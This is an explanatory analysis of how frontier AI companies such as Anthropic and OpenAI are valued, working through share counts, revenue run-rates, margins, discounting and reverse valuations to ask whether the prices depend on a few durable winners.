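# Valuations of frontier AI companies and the assumption of a few durable winners

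## What are investors buying, and at what price?

A frontier AI company develops models that are among the most capable available. Two of the best known, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, do little besides develop AI. Most of their rivals belong to larger firms. Google and Meta, which make most of their money from advertising, build the Gemini and Muse models, and SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, has absorbed xAI, which makes the Grok models. In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

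Anyone with a brokerage account can buy Anthropic shares, which have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. OpenAI is still private and sells stakes only in negotiated funding rounds. Zhipu and MiniMax, two of the Chinese developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Investors can buy into the other developers only through companies that also have other businesses. Alphabet, Google's parent, owns a search engine and a cloud business as well as Gemini. Google also owns 13.4% of Anthropic, a competitor, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of Anthropic's final prospectus. Amazon owns another 14.6%, but Bercea warns in *Anthropic IPO*, a guide on a comparison site that earns referral fees, that Anthropic is only one of many things behind the return on Amazon stock. It is hard to separate the value of AI models from the share price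 of these larger companies, so most of the evidence on what investors will pay has to come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's shareholders value the company at about $2.2 trillion and OpenAI is asking new investors to accept a valuation of $1.25 trillion, yet both companies lost money on their operations in the latest quarter. Only very large and lasting profits could justify these valuations. The common explanation is that investors expect a few companies to keep high margins for many years in an oligopoly, a market where each of the few sellers is large enough to affect the price. The common objection is that smartphones also looked likely to reward only a few firms, but most makers ended up selling near-identical handsets for little profit. The questions are whether these valuations depend on a few lasting winners and whether the history of smartphones is evidence against expecting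 them.

### Anthropic's listing and its price since

Anthropic's last private funding round, in May 2026, valued it at $965 billion including the new money. In November it offered shares to the public at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had announced eight days earlier. Under the final terms, investors bought 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). Seven business partners (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC) bought a further $26.0 billion of non-voting stock at the same price. They had promised fixed sums in advance, so they did not help set the price. Most of them also sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, which makes their purchases weaker evidence of the company's value than the public's.

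Public buyers get a claim on profits and very little control. At Anthropic, a single share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with the US regulator before listing. A trust with no financial interest can also choose most of the board. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated mission and the interests of others it affects.

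The share price has swung widely. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the first trade was at $111.50 and the first day closed at $97.17. According to 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the price had fallen to $73.85 by 25 November, less than the first buyers had paid in the offering, but closed at a record $121.04 on 3 December, 46% above the offer price. The report attributes part of the volatility to the small number of shares available to trade. The public offering covered only about 8% of the company's shares. Many more will reach the market as the restrictions on earlier holders expire: Bercea lists up to 303 million on 15 December, the same again on 5 January, and billions during 2027. A price set by trading in so few of the shares is provisional, and a buyer of the whole company could not expect to pay it.

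### Two values for the same closing price

A valuation is the price put on a whole company. For a listed company, it is the share price times the number of shares, so valuations based on the same share price can differ widely if they use different share counts. Anthropic's shares closed at $97 on their first day of public trading. At that price, The Straits Times valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at about $1.3 trillion.

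The two published values differ because each is the closing price times a different share count. Cape Fear Advisors took both counts from the final prospectus. After the offering and the sale to partners, 13.22 billion shares existed. By the newsletter's calculation, adding every further share that Anthropic has promised under its employee plans and financing contracts brings the total to 18.14 billion, the fully diluted count.

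| Count | Shares | At $83 (offer price) | At $97.17 (first close) | At $121.04 (3 December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in existence | 13.22 billion | $1.10 trillion | $1.28 trillion | $1.60 trillion |
| Fully diluted | 18.14 billion | $1.51 trillion | $1.76 trillion | $2.20 trillion |

The banks that sold the issue later used their option to sell 147 million extra shares, which raises each figure by about 1%.

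Employee options, restricted stock units and Amazon's convertible loans account for most of the 4.9 billion unissued shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) found 1.77 billion shares under options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units, which are shares that employees receive after a period of service. Amazon can claim about 1.55 billion more by converting loans it made to Anthropic years ago. Cape Fear Advisors counts the options net of the shares Anthropic is assumed to buy back with the cash employees pay to exercise them, which is the usual method.

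The fully diluted count is better for judging how much Anthropic must earn to justify its price. Amazon's loans convert at about $3.37 a share, so any sensible holder would convert them at a share price of $121, and today's buyer will have to split future profits with Amazon and the employees. The count is slightly too high if some staff leave before their shares vest, but that error is small beside the 37% gap between the two counts. Headlines mix the two counts. 快科技, for instance, put the company at under $1 trillion on 25 November, which is right for existing shares, but the fully diluted low was about $1.34 trillion. Every Anthropic value from here on is fully diluted.

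### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI has no market price. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026. It is now trying to raise $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, having cut both figures from earlier plans, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Faisal's *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (2026). *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, puts the original fundraising target at $30 billion and the amount raised by 6 November at about $11 billion, so the $1.25 trillion valuation is still an asking price.

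A public listing would settle the matter, but OpenAI's has slipped. In June the company announced that it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement, adding that "it may be a while", according to the timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. OpenAI is now preparing to list in the first half of 2027.

SpaceX came to market before either of them. In June 2026 it raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, the largest listing ever at the time. The Straits Times reports that it ended its first day at $2.1 trillion and had fallen to about $1.95 trillion by 19 November. Dividing that by the group's revenue would not give a usable figure for AI, because the revenue comes from launches and satellite internet as well as models. The group's AI subsidiary, SpaceXAI, also has contracts running into 2029 to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity. SpaceX shareholders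 therefore own a business that both competes with Anthropic and supplies it, and they could do well even if Grok did not.

### Revenue, recorded and projected

Companies growing this fast prefer to quote run-rate revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year. Recorded revenue is what the company has already entered in its accounts. For a mature business the two are nearly equal. Anthropic recorded $4.59 billion of revenue in 2025, up from $386 million in 2024. By 31 October 2026 its run-rate had reached about $81 billion, up from $71 billion a month earlier. Both the recorded and run-rate figures are correct, but dividing the current price by 2025 revenue would give an absurdly high multiple.

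In the most recent recorded quarter, July to September 2026, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion, twelve times as much as a year before. SmartAsset gives $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year. Growth is slowing. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports a rise of about 47% over the previous quarter, after about 144% the quarter before.

OpenAI's sales also grew by nearly half in the third quarter, but its annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its plan. People familiar with the matter blamed the weak reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. A company spokesman responded that the advertising business "is scaling rapidly". According to 虎嗅网, advertising brings in about $3 billion a year, roughly 6% of the total.

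Multiplying a quarter's recorded revenue by four gives a rough check on these run-rates. For Anthropic's third quarter, the result is $68 billion, close to the $71 billion run-rate it reported for the end of September. 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which puts OpenAI's at about $10 billion, or $40 billion a year. Yet OpenAI's annualised figure at that date was about $50 billion. Some gap is normal, because sales at the end of a growing quarter are higher than the quarter's average, but Anthropic was growing about as fast and its gap is far smaller. OpenAI's method may explain part of the difference. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) says the company adds income from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. The two companies probably calculate run-rates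 somewhat differently, and OpenAI's method looks more generous.

| Company | Price of the whole company | Revenue recorded, July to September 2026 | Run-rate revenue | Price as a multiple of run-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2.2 trillion (3 December) | $17.0 billion | $81 billion (31 October) | 27 |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion (asking price) | about $10 billion | about $50 billion (end of November) | 25 |

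The multiples are almost equal, even though Anthropic added $10 billion of run-rate revenue in October alone and OpenAI added none. Investors normally pay a higher multiple for faster growth, and OpenAI's struggle to fill its round at this price suggests that they still do.

### Margins, and a loss that is mostly bookkeeping

A company's value to its owners depends on how much revenue remains after costs. Gross margin is the share left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI company is mainly the computing needed to answer their requests. Before Anthropic published its accounts, the research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated the company's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter. It calculated that a margin below 35% would cut Anthropic's fair value by 70% to 81%.

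Operating margin is the share of revenue left after all running costs, including research and the training of new models. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, about 8% of revenue, and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, about 3% of revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to $5 billion of short-term contracts for computing capacity, which the company took on to meet demand. Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. Its revenue was about $10 billion, so it spent well over two dollars for each dollar it took in.

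Anthropic's net loss was $41.97 billion in 2025 and about $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, far larger than its operating loss, which was only $1.26 billion in those nine months. Net loss also includes financing costs and changes in the value of what the company owns and owes. Nearly all of Anthropic's net loss comes from its own rising share price.

Amazon's loans show how a rising share price can increase Anthropic's reported loss. Amazon lent $6.2 billion through convertible notes, which it can exchange for a fixed number of shares, about 1.84 billion. Accounting rules require Anthropic to record the notes as a debt at their current value, which is what those shares would sell for. When investors value Anthropic more highly, the debt grows, and Anthropic must record the increase as a loss even if it has lost no customers and paid out no money. At the $83 offer price the claim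 was worth $152.8 billion, which Cape Fear Advisors puts about $22.3 billion above the value in Anthropic's books. Until the notes for the remaining 1.55 billion shares are converted, each further dollar on the share price adds about $1.5 billion to the reported loss.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by a writer on AI, draws the same conclusion and notes that cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. He also calls the company profitable, which is too strong, since it had an operating loss of $693 million over the same six months. The revaluation reflects a real cost to other shareholders, who will own a smaller fraction of the company once Amazon converts. But the fully diluted share count already includes Amazon's shares, so anyone who values Anthropic on that count and then marks it down for the net loss is counting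 the dilution twice.

### Paying now for distant profits

A share is worth the profits its owner can expect, but later profits are worth less because money invested now would earn a return in the meantime and because those profits may never arrive. Investors account for this by discounting future profits. If they require a return of *r* a year, a profit of *P* in *t* years is worth *P* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today. At 10% a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth 39 cents, and a dollar due in twenty years is worth 15 cents.

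One might expect this to make the far future unimportant. For a young company the opposite holds, since it has so little profit in the near years to set against the later ones. Take an invented company that earns nothing in its first year, $1 billion in its second, and $1 billion more each year until it reaches $9 billion in its tenth. After that its profits grow by 4% a year for good. At a required return of 10%, it is worth about $83 billion today:

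- $7 billion comes from the first five years;
- $16 billion comes from years six to ten;
- $60 billion, or 72% of the whole, comes from everything after that.

If competitors instead catch up after year ten and the company's profits vanish, it is worth $23 billion, although its accounts would look the same for the first decade. The durability of the winners matters because a buyer at the higher price is paying mainly for profits after year ten, when rivals will have had the most time to copy the product.

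Anthropic's prospectus shows that investors who bought at the offer price of $83 were mostly paying for future profits. The company's tangible assets less its debts came to only $9.70 a share, and the prospectus reports the remaining $73.30 as immediate "dilution" for new shareholders. At $121 a share, the proportion paid for future profits is higher still.

A small change to the early years of a revenue forecast changes the later years a lot, because later growth compounds from the early figures. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in an October instalment of *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculated what a buyer at $2 trillion would earn over ten years if Anthropic's revenue grew at Alphabet's best ten-year pace from next year onwards. At the slowest of eight growth rates the newsletter measured from the company's filing, revenue would be about $193 billion next year, and the buyer would earn 11.4%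 to 13.9% a year. If the third quarter's slowdown continued, revenue would be about $82 billion next year, and the buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% on a US government bond. Two days after that analysis appeared, Anthropic's run-rate stood at $81 billion. Its sales would now have to stop growing almost at once and stay flat through next year to produce the lower return. OpenAI's sales were flat in October and November.

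## What would AI companies have to earn to justify these prices?

Nobody can forecast an AI company's profits in 2036 with much confidence. In a reverse valuation, investors instead start from today's price, work back to the revenue that would justify it, and ask whether that revenue is believable. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, has done this for Nvidia, Anthropic and the AI industry as a whole. In *Trillion Dollar Market Caps*, he works back to revenue because accounting choices affect it less than profit, and because investors can compare it with the size of the whole market.

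### Working back from $2 trillion

The whole calculation fits on one line:

*R* = *V* × (1 + *r*)^*T* / (*m* × *k*)

- *V* is today's price for the whole company.
- *r* is the yearly return that investors require.
- *T* is the number of years until the company matures, after which it grows no faster than the economy.
- *m* is the operating margin after tax.
- *k* is the value of the mature company as a multiple of that year's profit.
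- *R* is the revenue the company needs in year *T*.

In August 2026, investors expected Anthropic to list at about $2 trillion. Damodaran worked out what that would take in a set of slides titled *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026). He allowed the company a 30% margin, which he regards as a premium, and a required return of 10%, which reflects above-average risk. Anthropic would then need close to $1.2 trillion of yearly revenue if the AI market matures in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen. These figures imply a *k* of roughly 14. With 14.4, the ten-year case goes as follows:

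1. A buyer who requires 10% a year needs $2 trillion to become $5.19 trillion after ten years.
2. A company worth $5.19 trillion at 14.4 times its profit earns $360 billion a year.
3. At a 30% margin, it takes $1.2 trillion of revenue to earn $360 billion.

Over fifteen years the $2 trillion valuation has to grow to $8.35 trillion, so the company needs $580 billion of profit and about $1.9 trillion of revenue. Roger Montgomery's *A value investor’s framework for AI*, a fund manager's commentary on the same figures, gives a multiple of about 14.5.

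The multiple of annual profit that a company is worth depends on how long the profits last and how much of them the owners can take out. If profits grow by 4% a year forever and investors require a 10% annual return, each dollar of annual profit is worth about $17 when the owners can take all of it. But a growing company has to put some of its profit back into the business, and if it reinvests 17%, the multiple falls to 14.4.

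Prices have moved since August. To justify a valuation of $2.2 trillion, Anthropic would need about $1.3 trillion of revenue in ten years, 16 times its October run-rate of $81 billion. To justify its asking price of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would need about $750 billion, 15 times its current $50 billion. Both would have to grow by a little over 30% a year for a decade. That looks easy for Anthropic, whose quarterly revenue has just risen twelvefold in a year, and hard for OpenAI, whose sales have stopped growing. But ten years is a long time for either company to keep up that pace when its revenue is already in the tens of billions.

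In August, investors based the $2 trillion price on a multiple of Anthropic's forecast revenue for 2028, only two years ahead, according to a news report carried by the exchange operator Euronext. The forecast was $190 billion to $200 billion, so the price was about ten times revenue. A buyer who values the company this way still needs revenue to keep growing after 2028. It would have to grow sixfold from $200 billion, or about 25% a year, to reach $1.2 trillion in 2036.

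### What changes the answer

Small changes in the assumptions shift the required revenue by hundreds of billions of dollars, and some shift it by trillions. Each row below starts from a $2 trillion price and Damodaran's ten-year case and changes one assumption. In the rows that change the required return, *k* changes too, because investors who want a higher return will also pay less for the mature company.

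| Assumption | *k* | Revenue needed at maturity |
|---|---|---|
| 30% margin, 10% return, ten years | 14.4 | $1.2 trillion |
| Fifteen years to maturity | 14.4 | $1.9 trillion |
| 20% margin | 14.4 | $1.8 trillion |
| 10% margin | 14.4 | $3.6 trillion |
| 8% required return | 21.6 | $0.7 trillion |
| 12% required return | 10.8 | $1.9 trillion |
| Profits last only ten years after maturity | 6.2 | $2.8 trillion |

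A 10% margin triples the revenue needed, to about 3% of current world GDP. Even this estimate is generous, because companies with thin margins usually also earn less on each dollar they reinvest, and so must reinvest more of their profit to keep growing. If Anthropic's return on new investment fell to 10%, *k* would drop to about 10 and the company would need about $5 trillion of revenue. As an extreme case, Damodaran estimates in *Trillion Dollar Market Caps* that a company worth $5 trillion would need at least $8 trillion of revenue on the 5% margin of a good discount retailer. Nvidia, with a 53% margin, would need $483 billion.

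The return investors require matters as much as the margin, but nobody can observe it. In November 2025 Damodaran estimated that investors expected a return of about 8% from large American companies and 9% to 12% from riskier ones. Investors who treat Anthropic as an ordinary large company can justify a $2 trillion valuation with little more than half the revenue needed at Damodaran's 10%. Those who think it unusually risky need 50% more revenue than at 10%.

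The formula also leaves out the cash a company pays to shareholders or raises from them before it matures. Dividends lower the revenue needed, while selling new shares raises it because the new investors also want a return. The figures above are therefore too low for companies that keep raising money. Anthropic has just sold $91.6 billion of shares to the public, and OpenAI is trying to raise $20 billion.

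### How large is $360 billion a year?

No company with profits like Anthropic's has ever been worth $2 trillion, and few companies have earned close to $360 billion. *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026) lists the profits of the companies already valued at $2 trillion or more. In their latest full years, Microsoft earned $133.7 billion, Alphabet $132 billion, Nvidia $120.1 billion, Apple $112 billion and Amazon $77.7 billion. The $360 billion Anthropic would have to earn is 2.7 times Microsoft's profit. Inflation accounts for some of that gap, but at 2.5% a year, $360 billion in 2036 would still be worth $281 billion in today's money, about twice Microsoft's profit.

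Gerut also gives a much lower hurdle. The average company in the Nasdaq-100, an index of large and mostly technology companies, trades at 34 times last year's profit and 25 times next year's. At those multiples, a company worth $2 trillion would need only $59 billion to $79 billion of profit. This hurdle is lower because it assumes the company earns that profit now. Anthropic had an operating loss in its latest quarter, and each year its shareholders wait for profit adds 10% to what they need at the end.

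The 30% margin is ambitious but has precedents. Alphabet's net profit is about 33% of its revenue, Apple's about 27% and Nvidia's about 56%. Alphabet's and Amazon's profits include gains on their Anthropic shares, so they overstate what selling AI earns. Anthropic's operating margin in its best quarter so far was 8%, before tax.

### Few sellers, high margins and lasting profits

The formula contains no term for the number of sellers. Anthropic needs $360 billion of yearly profit, and it could earn that in markets of very different shapes:

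| Yearly revenue of the whole market | Anthropic's share | After-tax margin | Anthropic's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 trillion | 20% | 30% | $360 billion |
| $2 trillion | 60% | 30% | $360 billion |
| $10 trillion | 36% | 10% | $360 billion |

In a $6 trillion market, five companies of equal size could each earn enough to justify a $2 trillion valuation. In a $2 trillion market only one could, and it would have to dominate. In a $10 trillion market with thin margins, two could. So nobody can tell from Anthropic's share price alone how many winners its shareholders expect.

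People who say that investors are betting on "a few winners" usually mean three separate things:

- **Few sellers.** A small number of companies hold most of the market. This affects the share of revenue that each can win.
- **High margins.** Each seller keeps a large part of its revenue as profit. In the formula this is *m*.
- **Durability.** The profits last for decades after the market matures. In the formula this is most of *k*.

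Any of these can be true without the others. Two sellers of near-identical products can undercut each other until neither earns much, so a market can have few sellers and low margins. A company can also earn high margins for some years and then lose them when rivals catch up. In the last row of the earlier table, Anthropic's profits vanish ten years after the market matures, which more than doubles the revenue it needs in year ten. If they vanished after five years, it would need nearly $5 trillion.

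If the market is large enough, a $2 trillion valuation depends much less on there being few sellers than on high margins and durable profits. At a 10% margin, the company has to sell several trillion dollars' worth of AI a year. If its profits are short-lived, it has to sell trillions of dollars' worth a year even at a 30% margin.

Some investors do not expect a single winner. Evan Schlossman of Neostellar Capital told Gerut that one company is unlikely to dominate because no developer has enough computing capacity to serve everyone who might want to switch to it. His fund owns a stake in OpenAI, so he has an interest in there being room for more than one company. His argument is about capacity in 2026 and would weaken as more data centres open.

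Prices a year ago also gave little sign that investors were picking a few survivors. Jim Reid, a strategist at Deutsche Bank, argued in a note quoted by Fortune (2026) that as recently as October 2025 markets were priced as if almost every technology company would win. Early in 2026 investors changed their minds about one group, the software companies that AI might replace, which lost about $2 trillion in value by J.P. Morgan's estimate.

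### How large could the market be?

A company's share of the market depends on the market's size, and estimates of that size differ by a factor of thirty or more. Bankers and founders call this size the total addressable market, meaning the yearly revenue a company would have if it made every possible sale.

Anthropic planned to tell investors that its addressable market was over $30 trillion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting described by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*. That is roughly a quarter of world output, which is about $120 trillion. The company counted all the work that AI models could do in place of people, including legal drafting, accounting and programming, instead of starting from an existing category such as business software.

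Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called the $30 trillion figure nonsense, noting that annual US output is $32.5 trillion. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist at Backed VC, defended the reasoning in part. He said that if a product does an entire job, its market is arguably the labour market for that job. He expects professional investors to treat the figure as a mission statement and build their own forecasts, while small investors may take it at face value. He also doubted that Anthropic could keep a large share of the market, since customers may switch to specialised models built on cheaper open-weight ones.

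Earlier claims of this kind are not encouraging. In 2019 Uber claimed a $6 trillion market by counting all travel by private car and public transport in the world. SpaceX claimed a $28.5 trillion market before its listing. *Portents Of Doom* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) notes that $22.7 trillion of this was for business applications of AI, which is about 70% of what the United States produces in a year. Damodaran calls the bankers' $22 trillion estimate for SpaceX's xAI "more hallucination than estimate".

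The main weakness of the $30 trillion figure is that it measures the value of the work, not what customers would pay for a model to do it. Suppose a firm pays $1,000 for a contract review that a model could do with $50 of computing. If several companies sell models that are good enough, competition will push the price towards $50, and the firm will keep most of the difference. For the same number of reviews, the market for AI contract reviews would then be about a twentieth of the market for lawyers' reviews.

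Damodaran's own range is much lower. As Roger Montgomery recounts it, Damodaran starts from the roughly $65 trillion that listed companies worldwide spent on running their businesses in 2025. Most of this is out of reach because AI cannot replace materials such as rubber or wheat, so the realistic target is spending on labour. Total compensation of American employees is about $13 trillion. His estimate depends on whether AI assists workers or replaces them, whether it reaches well-paid work, and which industries and countries adopt it. Software and financial services, the industries most open to it, account for less than a fifth of the world's operating costs. His estimates range from under $1 trillion, if AI remains a productivity tool in a few industries, to over $10 trillion, if it replaces workers widely.

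To earn $360 billion at a 30% margin, Anthropic would need $1.2 trillion in revenue, which is impossible in a market of less than $1 trillion even with no competitors. A buyer at a $2 trillion valuation therefore has to believe that AI will replace a good deal of paid work, or that the company will find other ways to make money. In a $30 trillion market, Anthropic would need only a 4% share, and there would be room for 25 companies of the same size. Investors who expect a market that large don't need to assume a few winners, but the smaller the market, the more concentrated it has to be to justify the price.

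Today's market is far smaller. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI together were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, and it cited an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion. The two companies' latest run-rates add up to about $131 billion. If their combined revenue kept tripling every year, as Epoch AI says frontier revenue has recently done, it would pass $1.1 trillion in two years. Epoch AI itself calls such an extrapolation naive, and OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn is a reason to agree.

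### The big market delusion

A price that looks reasonable for one company can look impossible once its rivals are priced the same way. In *ChatGPT did this!*, Damodaran tested Nvidia's valuation in 2024, when the company was worth close to $3 trillion. To justify that value with its very high margins and a 60% share, Nvidia would have needed the AI chip market to reach about $1 trillion. The highest estimates of the whole AI market were then $2 trillion to $3 trillion, so chips alone would have had to take a third to a half of it. Investors who also bought shares in a rival chip maker on the same hopes were counting part of the market twice.

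Cornell and Damodaran (2020) generalize this argument in *The Big Market Delusion*. Entrepreneurs see a very large market and expect to win a good part of it, and their backers agree. Overconfident people are more likely to found and finance companies, so the market fills with companies whose owners all overrate their chances. A few may succeed and justify their prices, but together the companies are worth less than investors have paid, because customers cannot provide all the revenue that the owners expect.

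The authors give three cases. Damodaran (2019), in *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion*, tells them at length:

- **Online retail.** An index of a hundred young internet companies reached $2.9 trillion in early 2000. More than two-thirds of the listed online retailers then failed, and Amazon, which survived, lost 90% of its value.
- **Cannabis.** In October 2018 investors valued the ten largest companies at more than $48 billion, over 20 times their combined revenue. Cannabis shares as a group lost more than half their value within about a year.
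- **Online advertising.** In August 2015 Damodaran worked back from the prices of the listed companies to the revenue each would need in 2025. Facebook needed $129 billion. Together they needed $523 billion, although his optimistic forecast for the whole market in 2025 was $466 billion.

The advertising case is the closest to AI, since it involves large companies with real revenue, and it is the weakest evidence for the delusion. Prices never crashed, though Damodaran, writing in 2019, saw a slow correction. Since then the market has almost certainly outgrown his $466 billion forecast. Alphabet alone had $403 billion of revenue in its latest full year, most of it from advertising, and Meta and Amazon sold a great deal of advertising on top of that. An investor who had sold the leading companies because the revenue they needed added up to more than the forecast would have made a costly mistake.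 Anyone who applies the same test to AI in 2026 runs a serious risk of underestimating the market in the same way, even if the addition is right.

At the end of 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, Anthropic at $350 billion and xAI at $230 billion. Including the value that Alphabet, Meta and others drew from their models, Damodaran put the total at $1.5 trillion or more, on combined revenue of less than $100 billion. He thought that one or two of these companies might well win, but that investors were overvaluing the group as a whole.

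By August 2026 he was valuing all companies that sell AI products and services at a combined $5 trillion, which he thought was probably too low. He assumed a 20% margin, since not every company can charge premium prices. The industry would then need yearly revenue of $5 trillion, and so $1 trillion of profit, if it matures in ten years, and revenue of more than $8 trillion if it takes fifteen. These numbers imply a *k* of about 13, a little lower than for Anthropic, as expected with thinner margins. Roger Montgomery compares the $5 trillion of revenue with current revenue from AI products of under $250 billion. The industry would have to grow about twentyfold while becoming far more profitable. Anthropic's market price and OpenAI's asking price already add up to $3.45 trillion, so the industry's total value is probably well above $5 trillion now.

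### Could every price be right?

Defenders of these prices can reasonably argue that investors do not have to believe every company will succeed. Each price may reflect the company's chance of winning, so a company with a one-in-five chance of a huge prize is worth a fifth of that prize. The sum of the prices then measures the total profit that investors expect from the industry, but does not show how many companies will share it.

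Suppose five AI companies compete in an industry that will earn $1 trillion a year at maturity. Based on Damodaran's industry figures, those profits would be worth $5 trillion today. All five companies are equally likely to do well, and nobody knows which will.

| Outcome in ten years | What each company can expect | Price of each today | Sum of the five prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company takes everything | 20% chance of $1 trillion a year | $1 trillion | $5 trillion |
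| Two companies share equally | 40% chance of $500 billion a year | $1 trillion | $5 trillion |
| All five share equally | $200 billion a year for certain | $1 trillion | $5 trillion |

The prices are identical in all three cases but would differ later. If one company takes everything, its value will rise to $5 trillion as the outcome becomes clear, the other four will become worthless, and the total will stay the same. The collapse of four companies out of five would therefore not mean that investors had overpaid for the group. Find Way's *AI isn’t a bubble, say NVIDIA and Microsoft CEO at Davos* (2026) recounts a related point that the economist Peter Howitt, a Nobel laureate, made at the Davos meeting in January 2026. He called AI prices a "rational bubble" and expected it to burst when the winners became clearer.

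The delusion can still occur. In the example, suppose that one of the five companies will take the whole $5 trillion industry, and that each company's shareholders put its chances at 40%. They would pay $2 trillion for each company, or $10 trillion in all, and their probabilities would add up to 200%. No group of shareholders has made an obvious error, since 40% is a sensible guess about one company. Markets can easily end up in this position, because the people who buy a company's shares tend to be those who think most highly of its chances. Investors who own all five companies are better placed to notice, since their shares would together cost more than the industry is worth.

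The possibility of failure raises the profit a company must earn if it succeeds. To justify its price, if Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of success and is otherwise worthless, it would have to earn $1.08 trillion a year when it succeeds. That is three times the $360 billion above and eight times Microsoft's current profit. Defending the price as a bet on a few winners therefore means assuming that the winners will earn far more than the reverse valuation first suggests.

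It is hard to check whether investors have the odds right. In *The AI Disruption*, Damodaran (2026) argues that analysts should attach probabilities to their scenarios and calculate an average, but says this is almost impossible for AI so early on. The defenders can show that the prices need not contradict one another, but they cannot show that the expected total is about right, which is the point in dispute.

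### Paying for the data centres

Other analysts start from the industry's spending instead of share prices. The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, are building data centres to train and run AI models. Roger Montgomery says Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave have committed a combined total of over $1.73 trillion. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, estimate that the hyperscalers need $13 trillion to $18 trillion of revenue over ten years to justify this spending. They also report that Callum Williams of The Economist compared several independent estimates and found that they agree closely. On those estimates, companies will need an extra $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030, which is five to six times what they make from AI now.

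The multiple implies current AI revenue of roughly half a trillion dollars, at least twice the figure Montgomery uses. Bernstein and Cummings say their comparison uses the most general assumptions possible, so they probably count much more than sales of AI products. The gap between the two figures shows that analysts disagree even about current revenue.

Bernstein and Cummings consider AI a financial bubble, but their objection is mainly about timing. Cummings expects "trillions of dollars of profits", though not as soon as the investments require. Their hurdle cannot be added to Damodaran's, because when a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, the same dollar counts as revenue for both. A hyperscaler could also recover the cost of its data centres while shareholders who paid too much for its shares lost money.

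A financial model from mid-2026 puts spending, waiting and profit into one calculation. 华尔街见闻's *从故事到估值*, an analysis on a Chinese financial news site, treats the AI businesses of the hyperscalers and the main model developers as one company, for which investors are paying about $5.5 trillion. It divides the company's life into three periods:

1. In the building period, it spends a large sum on computing capacity and has no AI revenue.
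2. In the waiting period, AI revenue is a small share of world output, and the company must keep replacing worn-out chips. It loses money whenever its earnings before depreciation are less than the wear.
3. In the boom, revenue jumps to a much larger share of world output and then grows with the economy. The company has to buy more capacity to serve it.

If each dollar of an AI company's equipment supports one dollar of yearly sales, a quarter of the equipment wears out each year and the economy grows by 4% a year, the company spends about 29% of its revenue on equipment for as long as it operates. One dollar of sales per dollar of equipment is a good ratio for a business that needs so much equipment, and electricity companies get only $0.30 to $0.50. AI companies therefore need high margins before the cost of equipment, or even a successful boom will be worth little to their shareholders.

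In the model, AI's value could still double if its revenue reaches that of the electricity industry, about 3% of world output, and its profits are like those of software companies. If the revenue falls short, or the profits are closer to those of a utility, the investments destroy a great deal of value. The analysis finds hardly any industry that has combined revenue on that scale with profits that high. Damodaran's $5 trillion of industry revenue would also be close to 3% of the world economy in ten years if world output grows by 4% a year, so two quite different methods give roughly the same industry size.

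The results are sensitive to things that have nothing to do with the number of sellers:

- Each extra percentage point of world output that AI earns adds $0.9 trillion to $4.0 trillion to the value.
- If chips last a little over three years instead of four, about 70% of the value in the neutral scenario disappears.
- Each year that the boom is delayed costs $0.3 trillion to $0.8 trillion.

Even if the boom never comes, AI revenue of about 0.6% of world output, or roughly $730 billion a year, would be enough to avoid destroying value, though the businesses would then be worth far less than investors now pay. That revenue is several times what generative AI earns today. The model combines chip buyers with model developers, so it cannot show how profits would divide between, say, Amazon and Anthropic, and the developers could do badly even if the industry does well.

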